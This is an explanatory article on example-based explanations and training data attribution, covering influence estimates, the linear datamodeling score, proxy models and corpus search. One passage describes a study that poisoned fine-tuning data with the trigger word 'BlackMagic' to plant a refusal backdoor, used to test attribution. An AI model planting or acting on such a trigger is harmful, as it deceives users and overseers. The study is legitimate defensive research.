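# Example-based explanations of neural networks: what each method needs, and when records from training are worth keeping

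## What an example-based explanation is and what goes into one

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing examples, usually items from the model's training data. The query is the case someone wants explained, which consists of an input and the model's output for it.

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) give a typical example in *Responsibility*. They trained an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars, and it labelled a photograph of a dark cat "dog". The explanation is a single training picture from the class "dog", with a dark background. The two pictures have little else in common, and the researchers think the shared darkness misled the network. A second technique, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, supported this interpretation.

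A viewer may find the training picture persuasive, but the picture alone does not show how it is connected to the mistake. It may resemble the cat in some respect that the network uses. It may have changed the network during training in a way that later produced the answer "dog". Or it may be that the current network would change a good deal if it were trained further without the picture. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

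### The forms an explanation can take

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort example-based explanations by how the displayed example relates to the query and to the model. Similar examples are the training items closest to the query by some distance measure. A counterfactual example is the closest item for which the model gives a different answer. A semi-factual example is the farthest item for which the model gives the same answer. Influential examples are the training items whose absence would most change the model. Prototypes are typical members of a class or of a whole dataset, and most methods choose them without using the model.

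For the misread cat, a similar example might be another dark animal photographed from the same angle. A counterfactual example would be the nearest training picture that the network labels "cat", and a prototype would be an ordinary-looking dog. An influential example could be almost any training picture, even one with no visible connection to the query.

Some methods generate new examples instead of retrieving old ones. Poché and colleagues leave those out of their survey because generated pictures often look implausible and because the generator is a second model that the user must also trust. Retrieved examples are appealing because they are used in a familiar way. *Comparables XAI* (2026) likens them to property valuation, where an appraiser picks similar houses and adjusts their prices for the differences. But the appraiser states the adjustments, while someone shown only a training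 picture has to guess why the method chose it. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person thinks the colour was the reason but the model responded to the shape.

### Training, with a model of one number

Similarity can depend only on the pictures, but influence also depends on how training works. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the formula's output is on an example, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

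In a minimal example, the model has a single weight θ, which is also its output. The training data are the values 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)². The gradient, θ − z, is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as θ increases. At θ = 0, the gradient for the value 2 is −2, so raising θ lowers the loss on that value.

The fully fitted model has θ = 5, the mean, because this value minimizes the sum of the three losses. If the query's true value is 10, the model's loss on it is ½(5 − 10)² = 12.5.

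Nobody can solve a real network in one go like this. Training proceeds by steps instead. Each step takes one example or a small batch, computes the gradient, and moves the weights a short way against it; the learning rate sets how far. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and taking the values in the order 2, 4, 9, one epoch looks like this:

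| Step | Example | Gradient before the step | θ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | −3.8 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 9 | −8.42 | 1.422 |

The run ends at θ = 1.422 with a query loss of 36.79, far from the fitted model. This makes the run the more realistic of the two, since training a real network usually stops before the weights have fully settled. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, sometimes with the optimizer's state, which is the running averages that many training procedures keep besides the weights. Saving a checkpoint after every step of this run would store θ = 0.2, 0.58 and 1.422.

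### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to remove it, train again and compare. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this back to work on regression from 1982 and define the influence of a training example as

influence = (query loss after training without the example) − (query loss after training on everything)

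For the fully fitted one-number model the arithmetic is short.

| Value removed | New θ | New query loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 24.5 | +12 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10.125 | −2.375 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.125 | −6.375 |

The query loss nearly doubles without the 9, so the 9 was helping. The other two values were pulling θ away from 10. Hammoudeh and Lowd call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. The sign convention varies. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so readers should check the order before comparing scores from two papers.

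The definition has two problems. It requires n + 1 trainings for a dataset of n examples, which is infeasible for a large network. It also misses the joint effect of examples. Removing both 2 and 4 leaves θ = 9 and a query loss of 0.5, a change of −12, but the changes from removing each separately add up to only −8.75. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in real data, too, a group of related examples generally has more influence than the sum of its members' individual influences. If a dataset holds many near-copies of the dark dog picture, each could appear unimportant under leave-one-out retraining even though together they caused the error.

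### Resemblance, contribution and sensitivity

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's contribution without comparing the example with the query. Ranking examples by resemblance can give a quite different order. In the one-number model, a search for training values near the output of 5 would return 4 first, but removing 4 changes the query loss less than removing either of the other two values. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) similarly note that how alike two pictures look is only a partial guide to how much training on one affects the model's output for the other.

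Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of influence estimates for language models in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property of text, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and removed every sentence with that property from a training corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. When only the first model got a test sentence right, the removed sentences had evidently taught it the property, so a good influence estimate should rank them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property. This may be partly estimation error, since the scores only approximate retraining. It may also partly reflect real influence, because earlier experiments with filtered corpora found that models also learn a construction from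 related ones. Users who expect influential examples to resemble the query will therefore sometimes be puzzled by correct ones.

Sensitivity is how a finished model's output would change if training continued without a given example. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who has the finished model but cannot redo its training. The user can still train it a little further, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the two outputs on the query. Wei and colleagues use the run on all the data as the baseline because a model that has not converged will keep changing even if no example is removed, and they average over the random order of the examples. The difference does not show how much the example shaped the model during the original training, since an early example can influence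 the whole run and still have little effect on the final weights.

Whichever of these a method measures, it ranks the whole training set, but a person can look at perhaps five or ten items. The usual choice is to show the top of an influence ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) argue against this in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* because the top tends to contain outliers that are influential for almost any query, and items that duplicate one another. They scored each selection by how well a weighted mix of the selected examples' gradients reproduces the query's gradient. By this measure, common selection rules often did worse than picking at random. They devised the measure themselves, but it correlated with the results of a separate experiment in which they trained the model briefly on the chosen examples and checked whether its original answer became more likely.

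### One particular model, or the average model

Training twice on the same data rarely gives the same network, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, determines both. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models.

The question "what if this example had been absent?" has two versions. The single-model question is how this trained model would have differed without the example if the starting weights, data order and all other randomness had stayed the same. The average-model question is how models from this training procedure would differ without the example, on average over random seeds.

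For the fully fitted one-number model, the single-model and average-model questions have the same answer, because the mean of 2, 4 and 9 does not depend on their order. For the three-step run, the answers differ. In the original run, skipping the step on 9 leaves θ at 0.58 and the query loss at 44.37, a rise of 7.58, which is the answer to the single-model question. If the order had been 9, 4, 2, the complete run would have ended at θ = 1.289, and skipping the 9 would have raised the loss by 6.62. Across all six possible orders, the rise ranges from 6.60 to 7.61, and its average, 7.09, is the answer to the average-model question about the procedure.

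The gap is small here because the run is tiny. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) studies the single-model version, which it calls trajectory-specific leave-one-out. This is the change in loss from removing a data point during one run, keeping that run's batches and starting weights the same. Identical copies of a data point can receive different values depending on when training used them, whereas a score computed from the final weights alone must give them the same value.

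Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain what randomness does to any attempt at prediction. Suppose a method predicts a model's output from the choice of training data. Its expected squared error is

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across training runs

Better methods can shrink the first term. They cannot shrink the second without knowing the random choices made in training, because the data did not cause that variation. Fixing the seeds and the data order removes the second term, which makes an exact answer possible, at least in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom add that a perfect method for single models would also give the average if repeated over seeds, while a method that predicts the average perfectly may still be wrong about every individual model.

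The single-model question seems right for the owner of the cat, because one particular network made the mistake and it doesn't matter what other networks trained the same way would have done. The average over such networks is more useful to someone deciding which data to drop before the next training run, but it can hide changes in how much their predictions vary. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal moved the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models vary far more.

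### The four inputs

An explanation of any of these kinds draws on up to four inputs:

- the trained model, meaning its final weights and the means to run it;
- the training data;
- training records, which are anything saved from the training run besides the final weights: checkpoints, the data order, random seeds, per-example gradients or weight changes;
- a scoring step, the computation that ranks the training examples for a query.

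The questions a researcher can answer depend on what they have from training. Wei and colleagues distinguish three situations. With the training procedure and the resources to rerun it, a researcher can retrain on altered data, and the findings concern the procedure. With checkpoints and details such as the learning rate, the researcher can trace the influence of examples through the original run. With only the final model, the researcher can study only that model's sensitivity. The single-model question requires the most records, since rerunning one particular training run requires its seeds and its data order. The average-model question needs no records from the original run, but it needs many trainings. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's average effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the number needed.

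Khadivpour and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most example-based methods require a trained model, the training data and "an additional evaluation process or series of metrics", whereas theirs requires only the data and access to the model during training. "Evaluation" here means scoring the examples after training to find out which ones matter, not testing whether an explanation is right. If a method skips the scoring, its explanations still need to be tested.

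The claim describes their method fairly. The method logs how much each example changes each weight during training, so answering a query takes little more than a lookup. But access to the model during training is no lighter a requirement than a scoring step, because someone has to arrange the logging in advance, and computing on the finished weights can't replace a missing log. Wei and colleagues point out that people now routinely download models that others have trained, and those people usually have no such access.

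Khadivpour and colleagues' second argument is better. They argue that most earlier methods are meant to establish something about the training set in general, often by approximating leave-one-out retraining, and so don't address how one particular set of weights came about. In the terms above, they want an explanation of the single model.

### Scoring the scores

Testing a method's scores again requires retraining the model. Removing one example at a time is a poor test because the effect is hard to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. Park and colleagues instead remove many examples at once. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) has become the standard measure in training data attribution, the research field concerned with scoring each training example for its effect on a model's output.

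The tester draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records its output f(Sⱼ) on the query. The method under test supplies one score τᵢ for each training example. Its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

g(Sⱼ) = sum of τᵢ over all examples i in Sⱼ

LDS = ρ( [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)], [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] )

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the numbers. The tester then averages the result over many queries. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough.

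The training values of the fully fitted one-number model form three subsets of two. Retraining on them gives query losses of 24.5 for {2, 4}, 10.125 for {2, 9} and 6.125 for {4, 9}. The LDS adds up the effects of including examples, so each value's score is its leave-one-out change with the sign reversed: −12 for the 9, 2.375 for the 4 and 6.375 for the 2. Adding the scores in each subset gives 8.75, −5.625 and −9.625, in the same order. These sums are useless as predictions of the loss, which cannot be negative here, but they rank the subsets correctly, so the LDS is 1. Swapping the scores of 2 and 4 puts the last two subsets in the wrong order and lowers the LDS to 0.5.

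An LDS of 1 therefore means that the method ranks the subsets exactly as retraining does, and an LDS of 0 means that its ranking is unrelated to the real one. At 0.3, the method can pick which of two random subsets gives the higher output about six times in ten, compared with five for guessing. That conversion assumes that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found to be a good approximation in their tests. Published results cover most of the range. When Ilyas and Engstrom retrained image classifiers without a random 1 per cent of the data, holding all other randomness fixed, their own method reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

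In its standard form, however, the LDS addresses the average-model question. The output f(Sⱼ) is an expectation over seeds, which testers approximate by training a handful of models per subset. The remaining noise pulls every method's score toward zero. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, Vary and colleagues estimate that training noise causes 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of data. By their formula, even a perfect predictor of the average output would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retrainings and about 0.77 with averages of five. On such a model, an LDS of 0.3 measured with one seed per subset indicates a much better method than an LDS of 0.3 measured with twenty.

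## Listing what you have, and what to do when the model or the data is missing

Before choosing a method, the person explaining an output should write down whether they have the finished weights or can only query the model, whether they have the training data or only a description of it, whether anyone kept records of the training run, and whether there is enough computing power to train again. The answers rule out many methods.

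### Who usually has what

Wei and colleagues distinguish three access settings and assume in all of them that the training data is available. A person attributes the training algorithm if it is available, the trajectory of one run if checkpoints are available, and just the finished model if nothing else is available.

Retraining that costs too much counts as unavailable. A large language model's developer who has all the training code but saved no checkpoints may therefore have only the final model to work with. In other cases, developers usually have the training algorithm, the checkpoints or both.

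People who download a model's weights usually get only the final model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper describing a software library for data attribution, that the language models Llama and Qwen come without intermediate checkpoints. Methods that trace the training run therefore work on these models only for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) that users do themselves. Someone who fine-tunes Llama can save any records they like from that stage, but for earlier training they have only what the original developer released.

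A customer who uses a commercial model through an API (an interface for sending queries over the internet) fits none of the three settings, since even the final weights are unavailable. *Daunce* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separates two cases. With strict black-box access, the customer can only send inputs and read outputs. API-based access also lets the customer have the provider fine-tune the model on uploaded data, which makes small retraining experiments possible.

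Outside auditors don't all belong to one setting. They might receive checkpoints if the developer consents, but otherwise they have only what any downloader or customer has. An auditor who can negotiate should probably ask for the training data first, because all three settings depend on it, and then for the checkpoints and the data order, which nobody can reconstruct from the final weights.

### Open models that come with their data

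"Open" often refers to the weights alone. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the public documentation of 41 language-model releases from 17 families, in a search that closed on 29 August 2026. It classed 27 as open-weight, including the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Mistral, Phi and Falcon families. None of the 27 met its criteria for replicable training data or for access to the training code. All 14 releases in the open-source group met both: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, Apertus, BLOOM, Amber, two K2 models, two Marin models, MAP-Neo, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT.

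The split is clean partly by definition, because access to data and code was one of the criteria for grouping the releases. Still, someone who downloads Llama does not have its training data, so they do not meet the requirements of even the final-model-only setting for anything the model learned before their own fine-tuning.

The audit did not check for intermediate checkpoints. Some recent releases do include them, in varying detail:

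- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters (weights), released with its data mixtures, its training code and checkpoints from every major stage of training.
- *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all its training datasets and its "major intermediate checkpoints".
- *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with 386 full training states, mostly 40 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or part of a word). Anyone can resume training from any of them. The release also includes the order in which training used the data, and code that regenerates the data behind any step.

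Checkpoints from the end of each stage let you compare the model before and after a stage, but they leave most of the training trajectory unrecorded. Records of the data order are rarer and, for some purposes, more useful. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), outside researchers took an OLMo-2 model at training step 90,000, sampled documents it had already seen, and tested which of them it could continue word for word. They needed the data order to know which documents the model had seen.

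### What each family of methods needs

The table groups methods by the inputs they use. The groups partly follow *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attribution methods by the quantity they estimate and the materials they require.

| Method family | Model | Training data | Training records | Scoring step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the corpus for the output's words | Output text only | Yes | None | Text search | None |
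| Similar examples, as the model represents them | Weights | Yes | None | Distance from the query to each example | None |
| Influence estimates from the final model | Weights | Yes | None | A gradient for each example, usually with an approximate Hessian | None, though some methods average over several trained models |
| Further training | Weights | Yes | None | Comparing outputs on the query | Short extra runs from the final weights |
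| Tracing through checkpoints | Weights at several points | Yes | Checkpoints, learning rates | Gradients at each checkpoint | None |
| Differentiating through the whole run | Weights throughout the run | Yes | Saved states, data order, seeds | A backward pass through every step | Replaying the run, or instrumenting it from the start |
| Logging each example's effect during training | Access during training | Yes | Per-example weight changes | Little more than a lookup | None |
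| Retraining on subsets of the data | Training algorithm | Yes | None | Comparing the retrained models | Many runs |
| Proxy model | Architecture, at least roughly | Yes | None | As for influence estimates, on the proxy | Training the proxy |
| Repeated fine-tuning through an API | Queries that return losses or probabilities | The customer's own | None | Comparing losses across the fine-tuned models | Several fine-tuning runs |
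| Generated or substitute examples | Queries or weights | No | None | Search, or scores on other data | None |

Only the last family works without training data. If the items in the records column weren't saved during training, the only way to get them is to run the training again. Keeping records has become easier. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library that captures gradients while an ordinary training program runs, without changes to the training loop, and can store them for later scoring.

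### Training a stand-in when the weights are missing

Someone who has the training data but not the weights can train a proxy, which is another model trained on the same data, and compute influence scores on that. Whether those scores hold for the original is an empirical matter. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested it. They assume full access to the training data throughout and describe five scenarios:

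1. The outsider knows the type of architecture and can query the model, but does not know details such as the number of layers. GPT-3 is their example.
2. The outsider knows the type of architecture but cannot query the model, as when a developer describes a model in a report and never releases it.
3. The outsider can query the model but does not know its architecture, as with the music generator Suno.
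4. The outsider has neither, as with a bank's internal risk model.
5. The outsider knows the full configuration but has no trained model and cannot afford to train one.

For the first four, the researchers trained a range of proxies and scored the training examples on each with TRAK, which works with compressed gradients. They tested whether each proxy's scores predict the behaviour of the original architecture by computing the LDS against 50 copies of the target network, each trained on a different random subset of the data.

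In the image experiment, the target was ResNet-9, a small residual network (a classifier built from blocks that each add their result to their input). It was trained on 5,000 pictures to tell cats from dogs.

| Proxy | Size relative to the target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
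| ResNet-9 with twice as many blocks per layer | 2.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even a proxy identical to the target reaches only 0.32 in this experiment. Under the normal approximation that Vary and colleagues tested, that corresponds to picking the subset with the higher output about 61 times in 100. TinyResNet, with 1.5 per cent of the target's parameters, would do so about 57 times in 100, ResNet-18 about 53 and logistic regression about 52.

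Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it belongs to the same architecture family as the target, and that its size matters much less. The claim about family seems too generous. Although ResNet-18 is a residual network like the target, it did worse than a convolutional network with no residual connections. Someone who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily have picked ResNet-18 and lost two-thirds of the signal. The choice of proxy also mattered for a six-layer music-generating model, where a three-layer proxy scored 0.448, close to the original's 0.458, but a nine-layer proxy scored only 0.287. The experiments do not establish why deeper proxies did worse. They may have needed more training than the fixed number of passes gave them.

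The distillation column shows whether queries to the target help. Distillation trains the proxy to match the target's output probabilities as well as to predict the correct labels. In the researchers' tests, it brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed their attribution scores, which got slightly worse for the plain convolutional network. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs even though the same training example would change their weights quite differently, and TRAK depends on that change. For an outsider who plans to build a proxy, a line about the architecture in a technical report is therefore more useful than unlimited queries.

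Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, give better evidence on size. They varied the width of a single type of residual network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19.

They also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and checked whether changing the dataset affected the losses of small and large models in the same way. It generally did, even for proxies that used 175 times less computation than the large model. On some tasks the proxy was a useful guide even though its own answers were no better than guesses. The smallest proxies, with 370 times less computation, failed on two of the six test sets, both of which test question answering. These language experiments swapped whole datasets, though, which is a much larger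 change than removing one document.

A proxy is a different network from the one that gave the answer. If somebody else's classifier misread the cat, a good proxy could show which pictures tend to push such classifiers towards "dog", but not why that classifier made the mistake when another with the same design might not have. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the LDS cannot test an explanation of one particular model's mistake, because it measures predictions about a class of models.

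### Scoring with a model that has not seen the data

In the fifth scenario there is no trained model, so Zhang and colleagues computed scores on networks with random starting weights. They tried four methods on small image classifiers. TRAK's scores were clearly better than chance, both at predicting how retrained models behave and at finding training labels the researchers had deliberately flipped. Two older gradient methods beat chance by a smaller margin, and the fourth did not beat it.

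They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on passages from Wikipedia. TRAK scores had an LDS of 0.161 when computed on the fine-tuned model and 0.182 when computed on GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The researchers also used each set of scores to choose the best 60 per cent of the passages, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each selection. Both selections beat a random one, and they did about equally well.

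This result does not show that the trained model is unnecessary. The difference is small, and at least a third of it could be ordinary variation between measurements, since the fine-tuned model scored 0.169 in the proxy experiment. Also, GPT-2 had already learned English from a large body of text, and fine-tuning on the passages only adjusted it.

More importantly, scores from the starting model cannot depend on how the fine-tuning went. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on these passages with two different random seeds produces two different models, but this method gives the same explanation for both on the same query. The method may be acceptable for choosing data, where the average over runs matters, but it cannot explain why one model made an error that the other avoided.

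The one-number model shows what else can go wrong. A simple gradient score multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient. The product is positive if a training step on the example would also lower the query's loss. With a true query value of 10, the scores before training (θ = 0) and after it (θ = 5) are:

| Training value | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = 5 | Change in query loss if removed |
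|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 20 | +12 |
| 4 | 40 | −5 | −2.375 |
| 2 | 20 | −15 | −6.375 |

Both columns of scores rank the values correctly. But with the untrained model, all three values look helpful, because the weight starts at 0 and each of them pulls it up towards 10. Only the scores at θ = 5 show that 2 and 4 hold the weight down.

The LDS does not reflect this difference. Each score at θ = 0 is twice the score at θ = 5, plus 50. The test compares subsets of equal size, so doubling the scores and adding a constant doesn't change the order of the subsets, and both sets of scores get a perfect LDS of 1. So a method can pass the test and still be wrong about whether an example helped or harmed. In a real network, the ranking may also change during training.

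### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers who can fine-tune a commercial model have another option, at least for the data they supplied. The method of Pan and colleagues fine-tunes the model several more times, each time on a different random part of that data, and records each resulting model's loss on the query and on each training example. An example gets a high score if its loss rises and falls with the query's loss across these models. The calculation uses only losses, so the customer doesn't need access to gradients or weights.

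In a demonstration, they fine-tuned OpenAI models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They had tampered with 500 of these by inserting the word "BlackMagic" and replacing the answer with a fixed refusal. When a later question contained the word and the model refused, the top-ranked training examples consistently included tampered ones.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers show selected cases but no success rate, and a plain text search for "BlackMagic" would have found the same 500 examples. Their quantitative test used a small image classifier, and the best variant had an LDS of 0.13 with full access and slightly less without it. The method also cannot cover the provider's own training data, which is probably where most of the model's behaviour comes from.

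### Searching the corpus for the output's words

Sometimes a person has the training data and only the text that a model produced. They can still search the data for passages that share wording with the output. The best-known system for this is OLMoTrace from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the OLMo models together with their data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds:

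1. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word somewhere in the training data and that is not part of a longer such stretch. Stretches may not run across the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the least predictable stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To do this it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so that long stretches with rare words get the lowest values.
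3. For each remaining stretch it fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, along with snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight. This ranking formula, BM25, is standard in search engines.

The search is fast mostly because an index, sorted in advance, lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a piece of the response is like looking up a word that is missing from a dictionary. One of the two entries next to where the word would be matches its beginning for at least as many letters as any other entry does, so one lookup for each position in the response is enough. With the index on 40 terabytes of fast disk, the search took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about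 458 tokens and needed no graphics processors.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the system to check facts, since a reader can open the source document and judge whether to trust it. They also warn users not to assume that the retrieved documents caused the output.

One reason for the warning is that a model can produce a passage without having trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collected passages that a language model could complete word for word, removed every overlapping training sequence, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed some of the passages exactly. In some cases near-copies with shorter overlaps had survived the filter, and in others the text was easy to predict. For those passages, a search of the original training data would have found an exact match, even though removing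 it did not change the output.

A search can also miss a source that is in the data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match in two, and the shorter pieces occur in many files. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but it no longer ranked the true source first for snippets longer than 15 tokens.

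The one-number model is an extreme case. Its output of 5 matches none of the values 2, 4 and 9, although those three values determine it completely.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how often text matching and influence estimates lead to the same documents. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, once with BM25 and once with an influence estimate that uses an approximate Hessian. For a small OLMo model, the two lists of the top 100 documents had 11 per cent in common on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for two random lists. Agreement varied widely between prompts, from almost complete to none. For a prompt about opening locked doors, the third-best text match was an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, which the influence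 estimate ranked 9,772nd.

These influence scores are estimates, and nobody retrained a model to check them. Still, agreement with text matching rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent when the researchers replaced a crude influence estimate with a better one, which suggests the overlap reflects something real.

Using text search as a first filter, and computing influence scores only for its results, would save a lot of computation but discard many of the documents that matter. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. But when Anders and colleagues used BM25, a text-search method, to tell the most influential documents from random ones, it ranked the influential document higher only 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

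A match is stronger evidence when the fact could have come from nowhere else. *DataDignity* (2026) created such a case by continuing to train public language models on invented encyclopedia articles and then asking about their contents. An attribution method receives the model's answer, sometimes the question, and the whole set of articles, and must identify the source article without needing the model's weights. Since the facts are fictional, a correct answer must come from the article that invented them or one of its variants. Thousands of pages repeat ordinary facts, so the wording of an answer usually can't identify the page the model learned them from.

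### Explaining without the training data

Without the training data, an explanation can still contain examples, but they cannot be the ones the model learned from, because the weights alone do not determine the data. For example, a model whose only parameter θ is the mean of its training data would have θ = 5 whether it was fitted to 2, 4 and 9, to 1 and 9, or to any other set of numbers with a mean of 5.

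One alternative is to generate a counterfactual example, a changed version of the query for which the model gives a different answer. The owner of the dark cat could brighten the background of the photograph until the network's answer switches to "cat", which would confirm that darkness affects the answer. However, Poché and colleagues note that counterfactuals give an idea of where the boundary between two answers lies, but not of how a change in the training data would move it. The brightened photograph cannot show whether the network learned to associate darkness with dogs from a hundred dark pictures of dogs or saw hardly any dark pictures of cats, and these problems have different remedies.

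The other option is to run an ordinary scoring method on a substitute dataset. Anders and colleagues also applied their comparison to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Outsiders cannot reconstruct these models' training data, so they cannot be sure that a highly ranked document was part of it.

The scores still show how the model would respond if it trained on the document now. Suppose someone scores the substitute values 3, 6 and 12 on the one-number model at θ = 5, with the same query as before. The gradient products are −10, 5 and 35. The value 12 scores as the most helpful, and a training step on it would lower the query's loss, but it had no part in making θ equal to 5. The scores might therefore help someone choose new data for further training, but they would mislead someone trying to find where an error came from.

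Zhang and colleagues treat the case without training data as a separate task, membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training set. This can help someone who already suspects a particular document. A positive result would establish that the model trained on the document, but not that the document affected the output in question.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries are unlikely to make up for missing data, because every method in the table that uses training data needs the items themselves, and a summary describes them only in aggregate. For example, Llama 1's developers named their data sources and the share taken from each, which is more than later Llama reports contain, but Ul Islam and Zaman still found that the model's data did not meet the standard for replication.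 They point out that naming a source such as Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, doesn't show which pages a developer selected or how they processed them. A summary could still help someone choose a substitute dataset from the same sources, or show that a whole category of material went into training.

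## Finding similar training examples with the finished model

Someone who has the weights and the training data can look for training examples that the network processes much like the query. Of the methods that use the network's internals, this one needs the fewest resources, since it requires no training records and no further training.

A network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, called activations. The search has four steps:

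1. Run every training example through the finished network once and store the activations of one layer.
2. Run the query through the network and record the same layer's activations.
3. Compute the distance from the query's activations to each stored list.
4. Show the k training examples with the smallest distances, known as the k nearest neighbours.

The activations stored in step 1 can be reused for every later query. For 50,000 training images and a layer with 512 activations, at four bytes per number, the store takes 50,000 × 512 × 4 = 102,400,000 bytes, or about 100 megabytes. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, and with 20,000 the store would take 4 gigabytes.

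For the photograph of the dark cat that a network labelled "dog", the search would show whether the training examples the network represents most similarly are dogs, cats, or dark pictures of any kind.

### Choosing a distance and a layer

The usual measures are Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the dot product, and cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length. These measures can rank the same training examples differently. Suppose the query's activations are (1, 1), one training example has exactly the same activations, and another has (10, 0). The dot product ranks the second example higher, 10 to 2, only because its numbers are large, while cosine similarity ranks the identical one higher, 1 to 0.71.

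Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, found that this happens in practice. They set three minimal requirements for a measure:

- Its ranking must change when random weights replace the trained ones. Otherwise it ignores what the network learned.
- The top example must belong to the class that the network predicted for the query.
- The top example must also come from the right subclass. To test this, they merged a dataset's classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top example shared the query's original class.

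They tested 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. The table gives a selection, with success rates averaged over the experiments.

| Measure | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
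| Cosine, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Not reliably | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The dot product does badly because a few training examples with very large values rank highest for many queries, whatever their class. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example, have the same weakness.

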